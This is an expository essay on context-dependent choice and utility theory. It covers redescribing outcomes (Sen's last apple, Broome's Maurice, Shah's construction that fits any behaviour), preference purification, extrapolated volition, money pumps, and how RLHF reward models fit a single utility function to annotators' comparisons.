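High stakes don't seem to offer the same protection. In an earlier survey by Richard Thaler, people demanded ten to a hundred or more times as much money to accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of sudden death as they would pay to remove it. The questions were hypothetical, but few things matter more to people than staying alive, which is also especially hard to value in money.

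## Can context be written into the outcomes?

The experiments on decoys, frames and mugs conflict with a context-independent u(x) only if the outcomes stay the same while the context changes. A defender of u(x) can argue that the outcomes change too. Giving up a mug may be a different outcome from never having had one, and winning nothing may be worse for someone who turned down a sure million. On this view, people who seem to reverse their rankings are ranking different outcomes in each context, and a detailed enough description of the outcomes would show it.

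### The last apple

*Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) discusses a guest who is offered fruit after dinner. She takes nothing if only one apple is left in the bowl, because she doesn't want to deprive the others, but she takes an apple if there are two. With "apple" and "nothing" as the outcomes, her first choice requires u(nothing) > u(apple) and her second requires the reverse. She also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, since an extra apple that she leaves in the bowl changes her choice between the other apple and nothing.

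Now suppose that taking the last apple is a separate outcome. We can give her these utilities:

- an apple, with others left in the bowl: 1
- nothing: 0
- the last apple: −1

She now takes an apple from the full bowl because 1 is more than 0, and declines the last one because 0 is more than −1, so one function produces both choices. The new description also seems fair, because whether the next guest goes without is a real consequence of her choice. The cake example needs the same change, with "the largest slice on offer" as a separate outcome.

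Redescription also works for the Allais paradox. Suppose someone's utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 1.2 for $5 million, but −2 for winning nothing after turning down a sure million. In the first choice, the sure million is worth 1, and the gamble is worth 0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.01 × (−2) = 0.99. In the second, she has no sure million to turn down, so winning nothing is worth 0. The 11 per cent chance of $1 million is therefore worth 0.11, and the 10 per cent chance of $5 million is worth 0.12. Like most people, she takes the sure million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second, and she maximises expected utility both times.

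Sen instead used cases like the apple to argue that we cannot tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside those choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Whether the guest's choices are consistent depends on how we describe them, and we prefer the description that makes them consistent only because we know something about table manners.

### Where to stop

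Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, examines an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers staying at home to going to Rome, and prefers going to Rome to going mountaineering. But if the choice is between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, so his preferences look circular.

Maurice explains that he would feel like a coward if he turned down mountaineering to stay at home, whereas there is nothing cowardly about turning down Rome. We can therefore split staying at home into two outcomes, and the circle becomes a ranking:

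home (having declined Rome) > Rome > mountaineering > home (having declined mountaineering)

Maurice's explanation is easy to understand, but writing context into the outcomes would have worked without it. Dietrich and List show that we can always do this by attaching the whole context to each option. "Home, from a menu of home and Rome" is then an outcome that occurs on only one menu. An observer can detect a cycle or a reversal only if some outcome appears on at least two menus, and now none does. So any choices satisfy transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, even random ones. Broome calls this the emptiness problem.

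### Shah's construction

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used a similar construction in 2018 to argue that any behaviour maximises some utility function, which others had noticed before him. It applies to behaviour over time and works as follows:

1. Take any policy, meaning a rule that specifies what the agent does after every possible sequence of events.
2. Let the outcomes be whole histories, each a complete record of what the agent observes and does.
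3. Assign utility 1 to every history in which the agent always does what the policy specifies, and 0 to every other history.
4. Compare the policy with the alternatives. An agent that follows it gets a utility of 1 whatever happens in the world around it, so its expected utility is 1. An agent that has a probability q of departing from it at some point has an expected utility of 1 − q.

The policy therefore maximises expected utility, however pointless it is. Shah's example is a robot that just twitches. Suppose it can either twitch or stay still at each of three moments, giving eight possible sequences of actions. The robot twitches all three times, so we assign a utility of 1 to that sequence and 0 to the other seven. If it had twitched only at the second moment, we would have assigned the 1 to that sequence instead. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*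 describes the function as returning 1 if the agent does whatever it in fact does.

Such a function is useless for prediction, because we have to know what the robot will do before we can write the function. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* compares it to explaining an event by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it. AI researchers later disputed what Shah's argument implies about goal-directed AI, but the critics generally accepted the construction.

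A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* considers several limits on utility functions that might exclude these ones, and finds a problem with each. Requiring the function to be simple would exclude human values, which are complicated. Requiring it to be comprehensible to a human would exclude the values of an octopus. Requiring it to depend only on states of the world, and not on how they came about, would exclude much of what people care about. In an example from Dietrich and List, a professor votes for a university reform if the dean followed the proper procedure and against it otherwise. The reform and its consequences would be the same either way, so her vote makes sense only if the outcomes include some history.

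### Counting what is lost

We can measure how much the theory loses by counting the patterns of choice it rules out. Suppose there are four outcomes and an agent is never indifferent between two of them. It can rank them in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. An observer watches it choose between pairs of outcomes in three contexts, say three roles, until she knows its ranking in each. If the rankings can differ between contexts, there are 24 × 24 × 24 = 13,824 possible combinations.

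A context-independent utility function requires the same ranking in all three contexts, so it allows only 24 of these combinations, or one in 576. An observer who has seen the agent's ranking in one role can predict its choices in the other two, and a single exception would refute the theory.

If the role is part of the outcome, there are twelve outcomes instead of four, and none occurs in more than one role. All 13,824 combinations of rankings then fit some utility function. Knowing the ranking in one role leaves 24 × 24 = 576 possibilities for the other two, exactly as if the observer had no theory.

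A smaller change weakens the theory less. Suppose we split outcomes only by whether the agent is acting for itself or for a client, and two of the three roles involve a client. The agent must then have the same ranking in those two roles but may have a different one in the third. This allows 576 combinations of rankings and excludes about 96 per cent of all possible combinations. So the theory can still rule things out after we redescribe the outcomes, but each difference we admit weakens it, and we need some way to decide which to admit.

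### Broome's limit

Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Taking the last apple is a different outcome from taking one of several, because it is reasonable to care whether the next guest gets one. In the disease problem, "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" describe the same outcome, because the wording affects nobody's survival. Someone whose choice depends on the wording therefore has inconsistent preferences.

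Maurice's case depends on whether it is rational for him to care about having declined mountaineering. If it is, staying at home after declining mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home without having declined it, and his ranking is consistent. Otherwise, the two are the same outcome and his preferences are circular.

As an alternative, Broome also suggested letting people split outcomes as finely as they like but requiring them to be indifferent between two versions unless the difference justifies a preference. Maurice could list two ways of staying at home, but if nothing justified preferring one of them, he would have to value them equally, and his preferences would again be circular. In the example with three roles, if the role never justified a preference, the twelve outcomes would behave like the original four, leaving only 24 combinations.

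Either rule makes the axioms informative again, but requires a judgement about which preferences are rational. Many people like decision theory because it seems to avoid such judgements. According to David Hume, someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched is not being unreasonable. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome distinguishes extreme Humeans, who accept any combination of preferences, from moderate ones, who accept any single preference but reject some combinations, such as circular ones. The moderate view appeals to people who want the axioms to constrain an agent without dictating its goals.

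Broome argues that nobody can consistently hold the moderate Humean view. If a moderate Humean lets people split outcomes however they like, she can never show that their choices are circular. If she adopts either of Broome's rules, she has to tell Maurice that he can't rationally prefer one way of staying at home to the other, and a Humean is not supposed to judge individual preferences.

Mamou thinks the moderate Humean has a way out. He points out that decision theory assumes a list of outcomes that captures everything relevant to the agent. Leonard Savage required that the description of a decision leave out no relevant aspect. The axioms apply once we have such a list, and Mamou argues that we need a separate theory of how agents represent their options to judge whether the list is right. We could then split an outcome whenever the agent cares about the difference, without asking whether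 it should. If a shopper cares whether a yoghurt has an odd number of letters on its label, then odd-lettered and even-lettered yoghurts are different outcomes for him.

I think this is the better standard for describing an agent, because an agent can care about things we find pointless. But it is harder to apply than Broome's, because we need evidence about the shopper to find out whether they care about a label, while we can judge whether the label is worth caring about just by thinking.

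### Choices nobody could face

Choices alone may not supply that evidence. Mamou imagines a second traveller, Mauricette, who makes exactly the same three choices as Maurice. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to staying at home, and she loves Rome even more. But if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she gets homesick. In her case we should split Rome instead of home:

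Rome (having declined mountaineering) > mountaineering > home > Rome (having declined home)

Both rankings fit all three choices, so an observer who sees only the choices can't tell whether the traveller is worried about cowardice or homesickness.

The philosopher James Dreier suggested also asking Maurice whether he prefers staying at home, having declined Rome, to going mountaineering. If he does, he evidently cares about what he is turning down, and Dreier would count his preferences as rational. Mamou objects that Mauricette would answer no, because she prefers skiing to staying at home regardless, yet her choices are as reasonable as Maurice's. We would have to ask her a different question, about Rome, and we would already need some idea of what she cares about to know which question to ask.

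Dreier's question also describes a choice that Maurice can imagine but could never face. If he could go mountaineering, staying at home would mean turning mountaineering down, which is the other way of staying at home.

The completeness axiom nevertheless requires an agent to make such comparisons. In the repaired version of the Allais paradox, one outcome is winning nothing after turning down a sure million. The agent must therefore have a preference between, say, $1,000 for certain and a coin flip that yields either $5 million or nothing after turning down a sure million. But if these are the only two options, there is no sure million to turn down, so the coin flip can't produce the second outcome.

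In the example with three roles, the twelve outcomes have 479,001,600 possible strict rankings, but the agent's choices reveal only the order of the four outcomes within each role. There are 13,824 possible combinations of these orders, and each is compatible with 34,650 complete rankings. An economist who equates preference with a disposition to choose has no basis for picking one of them. A philosopher who thinks preferences are judgements can ask the agent, but has to trust its answers about situations it will never be in.

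### Letting context select the properties

Dietrich and List propose a model that keeps the options separate from the context. A piece of fruit is the same option in every bowl, but some of its properties depend on the bowl. Being big is a property of the fruit, being offered alongside something covered in chocolate is a property of the context, and not being the last of its kind depends on both.

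The model attributes two things to an agent. One is a function M that specifies which properties the agent cares about in each context. The other is a ranking of bundles of properties, which stays the same in all contexts. If P(x, K) is the set of all the properties that option x has in context K, the agent perceives x as the bundle:

P(x, K) ∩ M(K)

The symbol ∩ means that the bundle contains only properties in both sets, which are those that x has and the agent currently cares about. The agent chooses the option with the highest-ranked bundle.

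Dietrich and List illustrate the model with four dinner guests. A bowl contains two small apples and a big banana, and the host then adds a small chocolate-covered pear.

| Guest | Cares about | Choice before the pear | Choice after the pear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnie | Size | Banana | Banana |
| Pauline | Not taking the last of a kind, then size | Apple | Apple |
| Coco | Nothing, but size if he smells chocolate | Any fruit | Banana |
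| William | The same as Pauline, but only size if he smells chocolate | Apple | Banana |

Pauline is Sen's polite guest. She always cares about the same things, and she ranks any fruit that is not the last of its kind above any that is. If the host removed one of the apples, every fruit would be the last of its kind, and she would take the banana because it is the biggest. For her, the model has much the same effect as splitting the outcomes. William would behave like Pauline if the chocolate didn't make him forget his manners. His concerns change with the context, so including politeness in the outcomes would still not give him a fixed ranking.

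We could give him one by including the smell of chocolate in the outcomes as well. Dietrich and List note that their model has two equivalent interpretations. An agent can have a fixed ranking of options as it perceives them, or a ranking of the options themselves that changes with the context. In terms of utility functions:

u(x, K) = v(P(x, K) ∩ M(K))

The function v is context-independent and u is not, but they lead to the same choices. Whether we put the context in the outcomes or in the utility function is therefore partly a choice of notation. An explanation is more informative when it needs fewer properties.

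The modeller has to decide in advance which properties might matter. Suppose the modeller lists only the fruits' sizes, whether there is chocolate and whether a fruit is the last of its kind. No version of the model with that list can explain why a guest will take only a banana from a bowl of several big bananas and several big pears, because the two kinds of fruit have the same listed properties. The model also allows an agent's concerns to change only if some listed property of the context changes. But if the modeller adds properties as specific as "being this fruit in this bowl", the model explains nothing because it would fit any choice.

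Dietrich and List argue that the classical theory has the same weakness, because someone has to decide what the options are before testing whether an agent ranks them consistently. They compare this to a mistake in astronomy. When Mercury's orbit didn't match Newton's theory, Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was pulling it off course. It was a reasonable guess, but there was no such planet, and Einstein's theory later explained the orbit.

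### When redescription is legitimate

A new outcome is a guess about what the agent cares about, so it needs evidence beyond the anomaly it was invented to explain. The explanation that a guest declines the last apple because she cares about leaving some for others passes this test easily. If it is right, she should also decline the last banana, and she should take the last apple if everyone else has gone home. She would probably give the same reason if asked. If any of these checks failed, we should withdraw the explanation.

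The disease problem is at the other extreme. To reconcile the two sets of answers, we would have to treat 400 deaths as a different outcome when a questionnaire describes the result as 200 people saved. Nothing suggests that people care about this difference, and most would presumably be embarrassed to claim that they do. We can write a utility function that fits their answers, but it only records which answer people gave to each wording.

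Mugs and lost millions fall somewhere in between. People feel regret, and they may well dislike giving things up, so it is reasonable to include these feelings in the outcomes. But we chose −2 for the disappointed gambler because it produced the right answer. If we infer the strength of her regret from her choices, it doesn't yet explain those same choices. The figure becomes informative if it also fits her choices in other gambles, or if it agrees with a separate measure of how bad she feels.

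Dietrich and List can also explain the decoy effect in two ways. A shopper may want a beer that is better than another beer on the shelf, or the decoy may draw her attention to a comparison she would otherwise have ignored. Only the first explanation makes the decoy part of what she wants. Sales figures fit both, but we might learn which is right by asking her whether she would still want the same beer after the shop removed the decoy.

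The polite guest is the easiest case largely because we share her manners. An observer who had never seen people share food would have no more reason to distinguish the last apple from other apples than to distinguish apples by the weight of the bowl or the time of night.

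## Is context-dependence an error or part of what people value?

Taking the last apple is a different outcome from taking one of several if the guest cares about the difference. For most context effects, it is harder to tell whether people care. Sellers in Kahneman and colleagues' experiment wanted $7.12 for a mug that choosers valued at $3.12, and it is unclear whether owning a mug distorted the sellers' judgement or gave them something they valued.

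Many economists would say that context distorts a stable preference, which we could recover by correcting for the distortion. Some philosophers think that values themselves depend on context, because duties vary with roles and because people have no single scale for weighing one good against another. Some cognitive scientists see context effects as by-products of sensible shortcuts that people need because their time and attention are limited. Anyone acting on another person's behalf has to decide which view fits the case, because the views lead to different decisions. If someone would refuse $5 for a mug she owned but would take $5 over a mug she didn't own, the first view implies that one of these choices is a mistake.

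### Discarding bad frames

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) give a procedure for a planner who has to choose for someone whose choices conflict. They look for the parts of the person's behaviour that agree with one another and leave the rest undecided, without assuming that the person has a hidden preference.

They first separate the options from "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation that may affect her choice but that the planner treats as irrelevant to her welfare. To tell the two apart, they suggest asking what would change if the planner chose for her. A red car would still be red, so colour belongs to the option. But the car would no longer have been chosen by her this morning, so the time of her decision is an ancillary condition.

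Under this procedure, option x ranks above y if a person never picks y when x is available, whatever the conditions. Suppose someone values the mug at the median amounts, $3.12 when she doesn't own it and $7.12 when she does. If the alternative is less than $3.12 in cash, she prefers the mug whether or not she owns it, so the mug ranks higher. If it is more than $7.12, the cash ranks higher. Between these amounts, her choice depends on whether she owns the mug, so the procedure doesn't rank the two.

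The ranking can't have cycles, though it can have gaps. Suppose x ranked above y, y above z and z above x. If all three were available, she could not pick any of them, because each would have another ranked above it. She has to pick something, so the cycle is impossible. Maurice's choices between pairs of holidays were circular, but suppose he would stay at home when he could also go to Rome or the mountains. Then home ranks above Rome and Rome above mountaineering. Mountaineering doesn't rank above home, because he stays at home when all three are available.

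To fill some of the gaps, Bernheim and Rangel would discard choices that people make when they misunderstand their options. In one of their examples, someone chooses x after hearing a description of the options, but chooses y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, we should go by the first choice. They call a choice a mistake if it was made under such a misunderstanding and conflicts with choices made without one. American visitors to Britain who look left and step in front of a car make this kind of mistake.

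Most experiments on context don't involve such an obvious misunderstanding. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a field experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen in which workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. For any given delivery time, workers were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. They all knew what apples and Mars bars were like, and that they got hungry in the afternoon. Perhaps hunger makes people overestimate how much they will want a Mars bar next week, or perhaps a full stomach makes them underestimate it.

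We can't settle which of the workers' choices to respect by asking them, because they would be either hungry or full when they answered. Bernheim and Rangel raise the same problem for people who choose one thing in advance and another on the day. If we ask these people which choice should count, they also answer at a particular time and in a particular context, so we can't use their answer to decide which context to trust.

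Keeping only the consistent preferences might also preserve the wrong ones. A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* loves their children and likes chocolate. At any given moment, they are much more likely to want a break from their children than to turn down chocolate, so their preference for chocolate is more consistent. They would still want an AI system to give more weight to the children.

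### Extrapolated volition

Another way to resolve conflicting choices is to ask what the person would want after more thought. In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an extremely advanced AI system should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes this as what we would wish for if we knew more, thought faster and were more like the people we want to be. The AI would predict these wishes for everyone and find where they converge. According to LessWrong, the result would generate the AI's utility function.

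*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later account on Arbital, describes three ways to extrapolate what a person wants. The first is to give her more knowledge. If a friend asks for orange juice and the fridge contains only lemonade, we bring the lemonade because we expect he would want it if he knew there was no orange juice. The second is to let her consider more arguments. Someone might give up a feud after a long talk about what revenge does to societies. The third is to give her more self-knowledge and self-control. A campaigner against green shoes might stop if she saw that her real motive was bitterness towards the people who wear them.

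*What are we assuming about utility functions?* states the hypothesis that would make this work for one person, that her values would converge to some utility function if she had enough time and resources to reflect. Arbital's version of the proposal does not require complete convergence. If extrapolated people agreed that they did not want to die but disagreed about pizza toppings, the AI should keep them alive and leave the toppings alone.

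Arbital also considers someone with circular preferences, who would pick onions over pineapple, pineapple over mushrooms, and mushrooms over onions. We could give him the topping he would pick from all three, or the one he would enjoy most. We could let him choose and just make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. Or we could explain that his preferences are circular and ask what he wants us to do. Arbital recognises that his answer might vary wildly with how we explained the problem, and suggests returning to one of the other methods if so. These are all reasonable ways to help, but they may lead to different pizzas, and his circular preferences don't determine which method we should use.

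Leonard Savage described how he reflected on his own inconsistent choices in a version of the Allais paradox with prizes of $500,000 and $2.5 million. Like most people, he initially preferred the sure prize in the first choice and the chance of the bigger prize in the second.

Savage then imagined that a draw from a hundred tickets determined the prizes. In each choice, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever option he took, so he ignored them. The other eleven gave him the same decision in both choices, which was whether to exchange a sure $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of $2.5 million. He preferred the sure $500,000, so he reversed his second choice and said he had corrected an error.

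As Infante and colleagues point out, Savage introduced a third choice and decided to trust it more than the other two. Someone else could go through the same steps but feel surest about the second choice. She would keep the chance of $2.5 million there and conclude that she had been too timid in the first choice. She and Savage would have started with the same choices and reached consistent but opposite preferences. So the fact that someone can reach consistent preferences through reflection doesn't show that she had them all along.

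### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues use "preference purification" to mean attempts to work out what people would choose if they reasoned without error. They mainly criticize the work of Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who want to help people make the choices they would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. In Thaler and Sunstein's best-known example, cafeteria customers' choices depend on how prominently the food is displayed.

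In response, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes cream cake or fruit depending on which is more prominent, and SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a memory that holds every published fact, and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how each food would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. But these facts may not determine how much enjoyment a given amount of health is worth. If his reasoning leaves the two foods unranked, and he feels the same pull as Joe towards the more prominent one, he makes no error in reasoning by taking it.

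This argument also bears on extrapolated volition, since SuperReasoner is much like the person Joe would be if he knew more and thought faster. Extra knowledge and intelligence would correct Joe's factual errors, but he might still not know how to weigh the facts.

Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats each person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell that causes all the person's errors. Psychologists have proposed mechanisms for the errors, such as wandering attention, but economists who use purification don't explain how the inner agent would form its consistent preferences. Slow, deliberate thinking, which some economists might identify with this agent, evolved later than automatic thinking and seems to help it with difficult problems. There is therefore little reason to expect deliberate thinking to have a complete set of preferences of its own.

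The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends purification as a way to measure welfare. He treats a preference as an all-things-considered judgement about which option is better, and argues that factors like the position of a cake should not affect that judgement. But he accepts that sound reasoning may leave some options unranked, and in those cases SuperReasoner could choose based on the display. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in ‘On the Econ within’, acknowledge that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticise.

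*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a different defence, based on the distinction between procedural rationality (how someone reasons) and structural rationality (whether her attitudes fit together). A purifier who appeals only to structural rationality can look for a consistent set of preferences without claiming that an inner agent, or anything else inside the person, produces it. But Savage's case suggests that several consistent sets may fit the same person about equally well.

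The two sides disagree less when someone has to make a decision for a person who can't be consulted. For example, a doctor may have to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers were inconsistent. One method estimates how strongly the patient overweights small probabilities and losses, removes these effects, and uses expected utility theory to choose a treatment. Infante and colleagues don't object if the doctor treats the result as a simplified model she needs to make a decision. They object only to calling it what the patient really wanted.

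### Duties and gaps

Some changes in ranking don't look like errors. Suppose a scientist reads a weak paper by a friend and can reply bluntly or gently. She should probably be blunt if she is reviewing the paper for a journal, but gentle if the friend has just asked her for encouragement.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) model how such rankings arise. They follow philosophers such as Joseph Raz in treating people as agents who act for reasons, and argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. In their model, a person first evaluates the options separately by each value that matters, such as honesty or kindness. She then weighs these evaluations against one another, in a way that can depend on context. Finally, she chooses an action based on the resulting ranking, which may be incomplete.

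We can illustrate this by giving the two replies scores out of ten and taking weighted averages, which is one simple way to do the weighing:

| | Honesty | Kindness | As reviewer (80% honesty, 20% kindness) | As friend (40% honesty, 60% kindness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt reply | 9 | 3 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| Gentle reply | 5 | 8 | 5.6 | 6.8 |

Her opinion of how honest and kind each reply is stays the same, but her ranking of the replies reverses. As a reviewer she owes the journal an honest assessment, and she would say so if asked, so it would be a mistake to average the two rankings or to ask which reply she prefers apart from any role. A defender of context-independent utility could include the role in the outcomes, which would be legitimate here because the reviewer cares about the duty itself.

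Other choices are difficult because weighing the options gives no answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone deciding whether to stay in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say that either is better. She isn't indifferent either, because if she were, a slightly higher salary in the new country would settle the matter, and it probably wouldn't. Philosophers such as Ruth Chang call such values incommensurable or incomparable, though they use the terms differently. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the term "preferential gap" for a pair of options that someone neither ranks nor considers equal, and they cite experiments indicating that people have incomplete preferences.

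An ordinary utility function can't represent a gap, because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention several alternatives, including functions that assign each option an interval instead. If a mug is worth between $3 and $7 to someone, she would sell it for $8 or buy it for $2, but she ranks neither the mug nor $5 above the other. If she keeps what she has in such cases, she will refuse both to sell a mug for $5 and to buy one for $5. An observer would see an endowment effect, even though getting the mug didn't change how much she values it.

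The constructive view needs a way to tell good constructed preferences from bad ones. If people build preferences from whatever reasons occur to them, a decoy can supply one of those reasons, as it seems to have done for Simonson's students. The scientist who owes a journal an honest review also has a reason for her choice, and she would probably still accept that reason the next day. A student, however, might be embarrassed to learn that a decoy had influenced his choice of beer.

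### Shortcuts

Someone choosing health insurance may keep the default plan because comparing the others takes too long. Suppose comparing them would take five hours and she values her time at $20 an hour, so the time is worth $100 to her. If she expects to save $60 by finding a better plan, she should keep the default, even though another plan is probably better. If she expects to save $300, she should compare them.

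Resource rationality, a research programme that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues associate with the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, explains apparently irrational behaviour as a good use of limited time, memory and attention. People may overestimate the risk of extreme events, for example, because they can consider only a few possibilities and it makes sense to include the most serious ones. Habits likewise save the effort of making a new plan each time.

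Most of these models still give people a utility function and subtract a penalty for the effort of thinking. In the insurance example, the default plan has no special value to her, and she would switch if someone showed her a better one without any effort on her part. Not checking is reasonable, but we would be wrong to infer that she likes the default plan best.

On this view, an effect of context should weaken when thinking becomes easier or a good decision becomes more valuable. The evidence is mixed. Plott and Zeiler found that training and paid practice removed the gap between what people would pay for a mug and what they would accept to sell one, but the effect of decoys seems to grow as people think for longer. Lack of time therefore can't be the whole explanation, though the brain may still be using its limited capacity well when it compares options with one another.

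Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a system trying to learn someone's preferences should give more weight to decisions she made after longer deliberation. That would help with the insurance plan but not with decoys, because Simonson's students thought longer when they chose the option that dominated the decoy. People may think longest about choices where their reasons are most evenly balanced, and those are also the choices an irrelevant option can most easily change.

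### The money-pump test

We might hope to identify errors by checking whether someone's preferences would cost her money. Suppose she owns A and has $100. One frame makes her prefer A to B, another makes her prefer B to A, and in each case she will pay $1 to get the one she prefers. A trader who controls the frame can do the following:

| Frame | Trade | What she has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Favours B | Pays $1 to swap A for B | B and $99 |
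| Favours A | Pays $1 to swap B for A | A and $98 |

She has A again but is $2 poorer. After fifty rounds she will have no money left. Each trade looked good to her at the time, yet in either frame she prefers A and $100 to A and $98.

A person who buys a mug only below $3 and sells it only above $7 can't lose money this way. A trader who sold her a mug for $2.90 and bought it back for $7.10 would lose $4.20. If b is the most she will pay and s is the least she will accept, a trader who sells her the mug and buys it back makes at most b − s. The trader can profit only if b is larger than s, and in the endowment effect s is larger than b.

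Because of the gap between her prices, she misses some good trades, such as selling the mug for $6 when she would have been happier with the money. But she never ends up with less than she started with. Infante and colleagues give the extreme case of a person who never exchanges anything. Nobody can pump money out of him, yet no ranking independent of what he starts with can explain why he keeps a mug when he has a mug and chocolate when he has chocolate. So being safe from money pumps doesn't require a context-independent utility function.

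Someone with preferential gaps can lose out by agreeing to any trade that doesn't seem worse to her. Suppose she has no preference between a mug and $5, or between $5 and a slightly chipped mug. If she swaps the mug for $5, then the $5 for the chipped mug, she ends up with a worse mug than she started with.

She could prevent both kinds of loss by remembering what she has had and refusing any trade that would leave her with something she ranks, in every frame, below what she had earlier. She would then refuse to swap the $5 for the chipped mug, because she used to have a perfect one. In the first example, she would pay $1 for B but refuse to pay another to return to A, because A and $98 is worse than the A and $100 she started with. The drawback of this rule is that she may be stuck with B in a frame where she wants A. But she can keep both sets of preferences without letting the trader drain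 her savings.

The rule protects her from exploitation by making her choices depend on her past trades, which makes her behaviour more context-dependent. Two people with the same possessions and preferences might respond differently to the same offer because one of them used to own something better.

Paying repeatedly to switch back and forth isn't always a loss. A driver may pay a garage to fit winter tyres each autumn and summer tyres each spring. After a year she has the same tyres and less money, but she has been safer. Similarly, the polite guest might pay a little to exchange her slice of cake whenever a change in the other slices made hers the largest. If she values good manners, each payment gets her something she values.

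A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* makes a related point about someone with Allais-type preferences who pays to flip a switch and then pays to flip it back. If she believes the switch changes the probabilities, she may think both payments are worth it. We can call the trades a money pump only if we already know she got nothing she cares about in return, so we can't use the test to find out what she cares about.

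### What people take back

People take back some choices as soon as they see the problem. Infante and colleagues point to energy suppliers that sell the same product under complicated tariffs. Customers often fail to choose the cheapest supplier for the amount they use, though presumably they would rather pay less. Similarly, nobody chose the worse combination of Tversky and Kahneman's gambles once the researchers had added up the totals. These are errors on any of the three views, because people can recognise the better option once they see it clearly.

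The polite guest and the scientist are at the other extreme. If we pointed out that the guest takes the medium slice only when there is a larger one, she would agree and explain why. She would learn nothing new, because she was responding to the larger slice on purpose.

The Allais paradox is harder to classify. Savage reversed one of his choices, but he was defending a theory that required him to, and he admitted that he still felt drawn to the original pair. Allais defended that pair as reasonable. So two experts who understood the conflict disagreed about whether it was an error. If someone revises her choices in a case like this, we should check whether she would have made the same revision if we had explained the problem differently or presented the choices in another order. If so, that is some evidence of an underlying preference. Otherwise, the choices she makes after reflection also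 depend on context.

The mug prices may not pass this check. Someone could probably persuade a seller that $7.12 is a lot for a mug she didn't own ten minutes ago, and persuade a chooser that $3.12 is not much for a mug she would use every morning. They might then both settle on $5, or they might swap prices.

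## What happens when one utility function is learned from people?

AI developers rarely decide which of a person's conflicting choices to trust before they train a system on them. They collect judgements from many people, in whatever contexts those people happen to be in, and fit one function to all the judgements. What the function represents depends on the statistical model they use.

### From comparisons to scores

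The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a language model that has already learned to continue text, and it has three steps:

1. Annotators see a prompt and two possible responses, and mark the one they prefer.
2. Developers fit a reward model to these judgements. This is a function that gives any response to any prompt a score.
3. They adjust the language model so that its responses earn high scores.

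The annotators never give scores, so the second step needs an assumption about how scores lead to comparisons. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which is also the basis of Elo ratings in chess. If responses a and b have scores u(a) and u(b), then:

P(a preferred to b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that leads by 1 wins 73 per cent of the time, and a lead of 3 raises that to 95 per cent. Fitting the model reverses this calculation. If 75 per cent of annotators prefer response a, its lead must be about 1.1, because the odds are three to one and e^1.1 is about 3.

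When there are many responses, a computer searches for the scores that make the recorded judgements most probable. It minimises the sum of −ln P over all the judgements, where P is the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. A judgement with P = 0.95 adds about 0.05 to the sum, while one with P = 0.05 adds about 3.

Boltzmann rationality extends the same idea to any number of options and to options with uncertain results. The probability of choosing option c is:

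P(c) = e^(β·EU(c)) / (sum of e^(β·EU) over all the options)

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. If one option has an expected utility of 2 and the other has 1, the person picks the better one 50 per cent of the time when β is 0, 73 per cent when β is 1, and 99 per cent when β is 5. When β is 1 and the choice is between two outcomes that are sure to happen if chosen, this rule is the Bradley–Terry model.

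Someone who fits this model makes mistakes, but fewer when the difference in utility is larger. Framing effects don't follow this pattern. If we pool the two groups who answered Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, about 47 per cent chose the sure programme. A Boltzmann model fitted to these choices would represent people as almost indifferent between the programmes, although a large majority in each group preferred one of them.

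### Red buses and blue buses

Under Boltzmann rationality, the probability of choosing a divided by the probability of choosing b is e^(β·(EU(a) − EU(b))). No other option appears in this formula, so adding a third option can't change the odds between the first two. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives for people who choose partly at random, and the psychologist R. Duncan Luce made it an axiom in 1959.

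Bierlaire's *Nested logit* works through a standard counterexample from transport research. Commuters can travel by car or by bus. Both take equally long, and utility in the model depends only on travel time, so the model predicts that half the commuters will take the bus. The city then paints some of its buses red and the others blue. The model now has three options with equal utility and gives each a probability of 1/3, so it predicts that painting the buses will raise their share from a half to two thirds.

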